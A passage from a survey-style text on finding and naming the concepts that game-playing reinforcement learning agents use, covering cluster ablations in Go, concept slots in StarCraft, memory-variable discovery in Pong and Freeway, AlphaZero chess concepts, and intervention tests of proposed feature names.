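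If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept by 2 raises the residual by 1. The model is also trained to give the right answer after people have corrected every concept. A model with 500 residual values hardly responded to corrections without this extra training, but responded strongly with it.

This is useful for correcting a model, but it doesn't make the residual readable. For an audit, using the residual only as a temporary check on whether the concept list is complete is safer. The designer can train one policy with the residual and one without, compare them in the ordinary and changed games, and then remove the residual before reading the rules.

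### Concepts found inside the agent

Researchers can look for patterns in an agent's internal values instead of asking people what might be missing. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) does this with agents that play Go on a 7-by-7 board. He sorts the internal values that a trained network produces for different positions into 64 clusters, then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current position's cluster. Assigning a position to a different cluster changed the policy's move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, so the policy depends on the clusters.

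To measure how much each cluster matters, Pravetz had the policy play random legal moves whenever that cluster came up. Without these random moves, the policy won every game against the program GnuGo.

| Cluster | Drop in win rate (percentage points) | Share of states | Drop for each 1% of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 48.2 | 15.4% | 3.1 |
| C47 | 9.4 | 33.0% | 0.3 |
| C29 | 9.4 | 6.3% | 1.5 |
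| C6 | 7.2 | 4.6% | 1.6 |

C47 was the most common cluster, but C16 had about eleven times as much effect relative to how often it occurred. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with C16. (Pravetz describes the win rate of 51.8% without C16 as close to random play, but his random agent won only 3.5% of its games.)

The clusters have no names, and the table doesn't show whether C16 represents good strategy or a trick that works against GnuGo. A trick is plausible, because one policy that gave the same output for every board still won 97.2% of its games. The clusters also vary with the random seed. When Pravetz repeated the clustering, the agreement score was only 0.214, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 is what chance would produce. Any name for C16 therefore applies only to one run of the clustering.

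The same method failed in the Atari game Breakout. The clustered policy scored 0.3 points per life, the same as random play, while the original agent scored 15.1. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's motion, which the clusters don't preserve. The method would probably have the same trouble in Pong.

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) train teams of agents that learn concepts while they learn to play. Nobody specifies what the concepts should mean, but each agent has a fixed number of slots for them, and that number still affects performance. With only 8 slots, performance dropped sharply in one of the harder StarCraft battles. Using 24 slots brought little benefit on small maps but gave more robust results on complex ones.

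To interpret the slots, Sun and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct an agent's observations from its concepts. They then measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each observed feature, such as the state of a particular enemy. They match every feature to a different concept, choosing the matches that give the largest total effect. In one battle, a concept matched to a particular enemy became much more active as the team began a counter-attack.

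This procedure can make a concept look more specific than it is. Suppose a concept affects the reconstruction of an enemy's state with strength 0.40 and an ally's with strength 0.39. The matching might assign it to the enemy, although it reflects both almost equally. The labels also come from a list of observed features, so the method can't name anything that isn't on it.

Another way to look for unnamed features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct an agent's internal values from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a game agent, this would produce a numbered list of features, and a person would have to work out what each one means by looking at the frames that activate it.

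### Variables found inside the game

COMET, the tool that Dillies and colleagues used on Pong and Freeway, searches the game rather than the agent for missing variables. It first looks for equations that link the visible objects to the game's internal memory. For example, it might find that the ball's height equals a memory cell minus 14. It then looks for an equation that describes how this cell changes. If the cell increases by the value of another cell at every step, COMET adds that second cell to its list and looks for an equation that describes how it changes too. The search ends when no new cells appear, which must happen because the memory is finite.

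The result can include variables that no object list would contain, such as the counters that control the cars' speeds in Freeway. A language model then reads the equations and proposes a name for each cell. In the ball example, it identified the second cell as the ball's vertical velocity.

COMET shows what an agent could respond to, but not which of those features it actually uses. It works backwards from visible objects, so it can also miss features that don't affect any of them. For example, a pixel agent could use a decorative background as a shortcut even if the background doesn't appear in COMET's equations.

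### What to call a discovered feature

People have to understand a discovered feature before they can add it to a list of readable concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) show in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that people can sometimes understand a feature without naming it. They looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Each concept is a direction in the network's internal values. They kept only directions that contained information absent from human games and helped another program choose moves.

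Four top grandmasters then looked at positions illustrating these concepts. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to prepare an attack on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters became better at finding its choices in positions based on the same concepts.

An auditor could similarly show people a set of frames instead of naming the concept. But requiring a concept to help another program wouldn't filter out shortcuts, because in ordinary Pong, following the enemy's paddle would help another agent too. The grandmasters also had exceptional knowledge of the game, so it is unclear how well less expert people would learn from examples.

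In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent new words for concepts that machines have and people don't, because familiar words encourage researchers to see what they expect. One of their examples is a unit in a language network that researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" as a machine concept, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

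This is good advice for Pong. If someone found a feature in a pixel agent that matched the ball's position in 98% of frames, calling it "ball position" would hide the shortcut. But a label like C16 already avoids that mistake, and a new word is no more informative until someone explains what it means. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may be describable in ordinary words, but argue that the description could be too long to use conveniently. An auditor needs the long description anyway to predict what the feature will do when the game changes.

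### Testing a proposed name

A tester can check such a description with an intervention, changing the named feature while keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the discovered feature responds as its name predicts. Dillies and colleagues did this with some of COMET's variables. For example, they set the cell identified as the ball's horizontal speed to zero, and the ball moved vertically.

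Suppose a feature discovered in a Pong agent could mean either "ball above player" or "enemy above player". The two names lead to different predictions only when one of these objects is above the player and the other is below.

| Ball | Enemy | If the name is "ball above player" | If the name is "enemy above player" |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | above | active | active |
| above | below | active | inactive |
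| below | above | inactive | active |
| below | below | inactive | inactive |

If only 2% of ordinary frames distinguish the two names, the tester needs about 1,000 frames to collect 20 useful ones. The tester can instead create those 20 directly by setting the positions in the game's memory. If the feature follows the enemy in all 20 and the frames are independent, we can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 86% of similar frames.

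The tester should then keep the named feature fixed and change other things, such as the score or the player's height. If the discovered feature also responds to these, its name is too narrow.

The agent may not use a feature even if the feature's name is accurate. To check, the tester can override the feature's value inside the network and see whether the agent changes its move, as Pravetz did with his clusters. If the move never changes across a varied set of frames, the agent may represent the feature without relying on it.

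If good play doesn't require a confirmed feature, it is safer to leave the feature off the list for the policy that will run and to include it on the list for auditing pixel agents. If good play does require it, the designer has to add it, train a new policy and read the new policy's rules.
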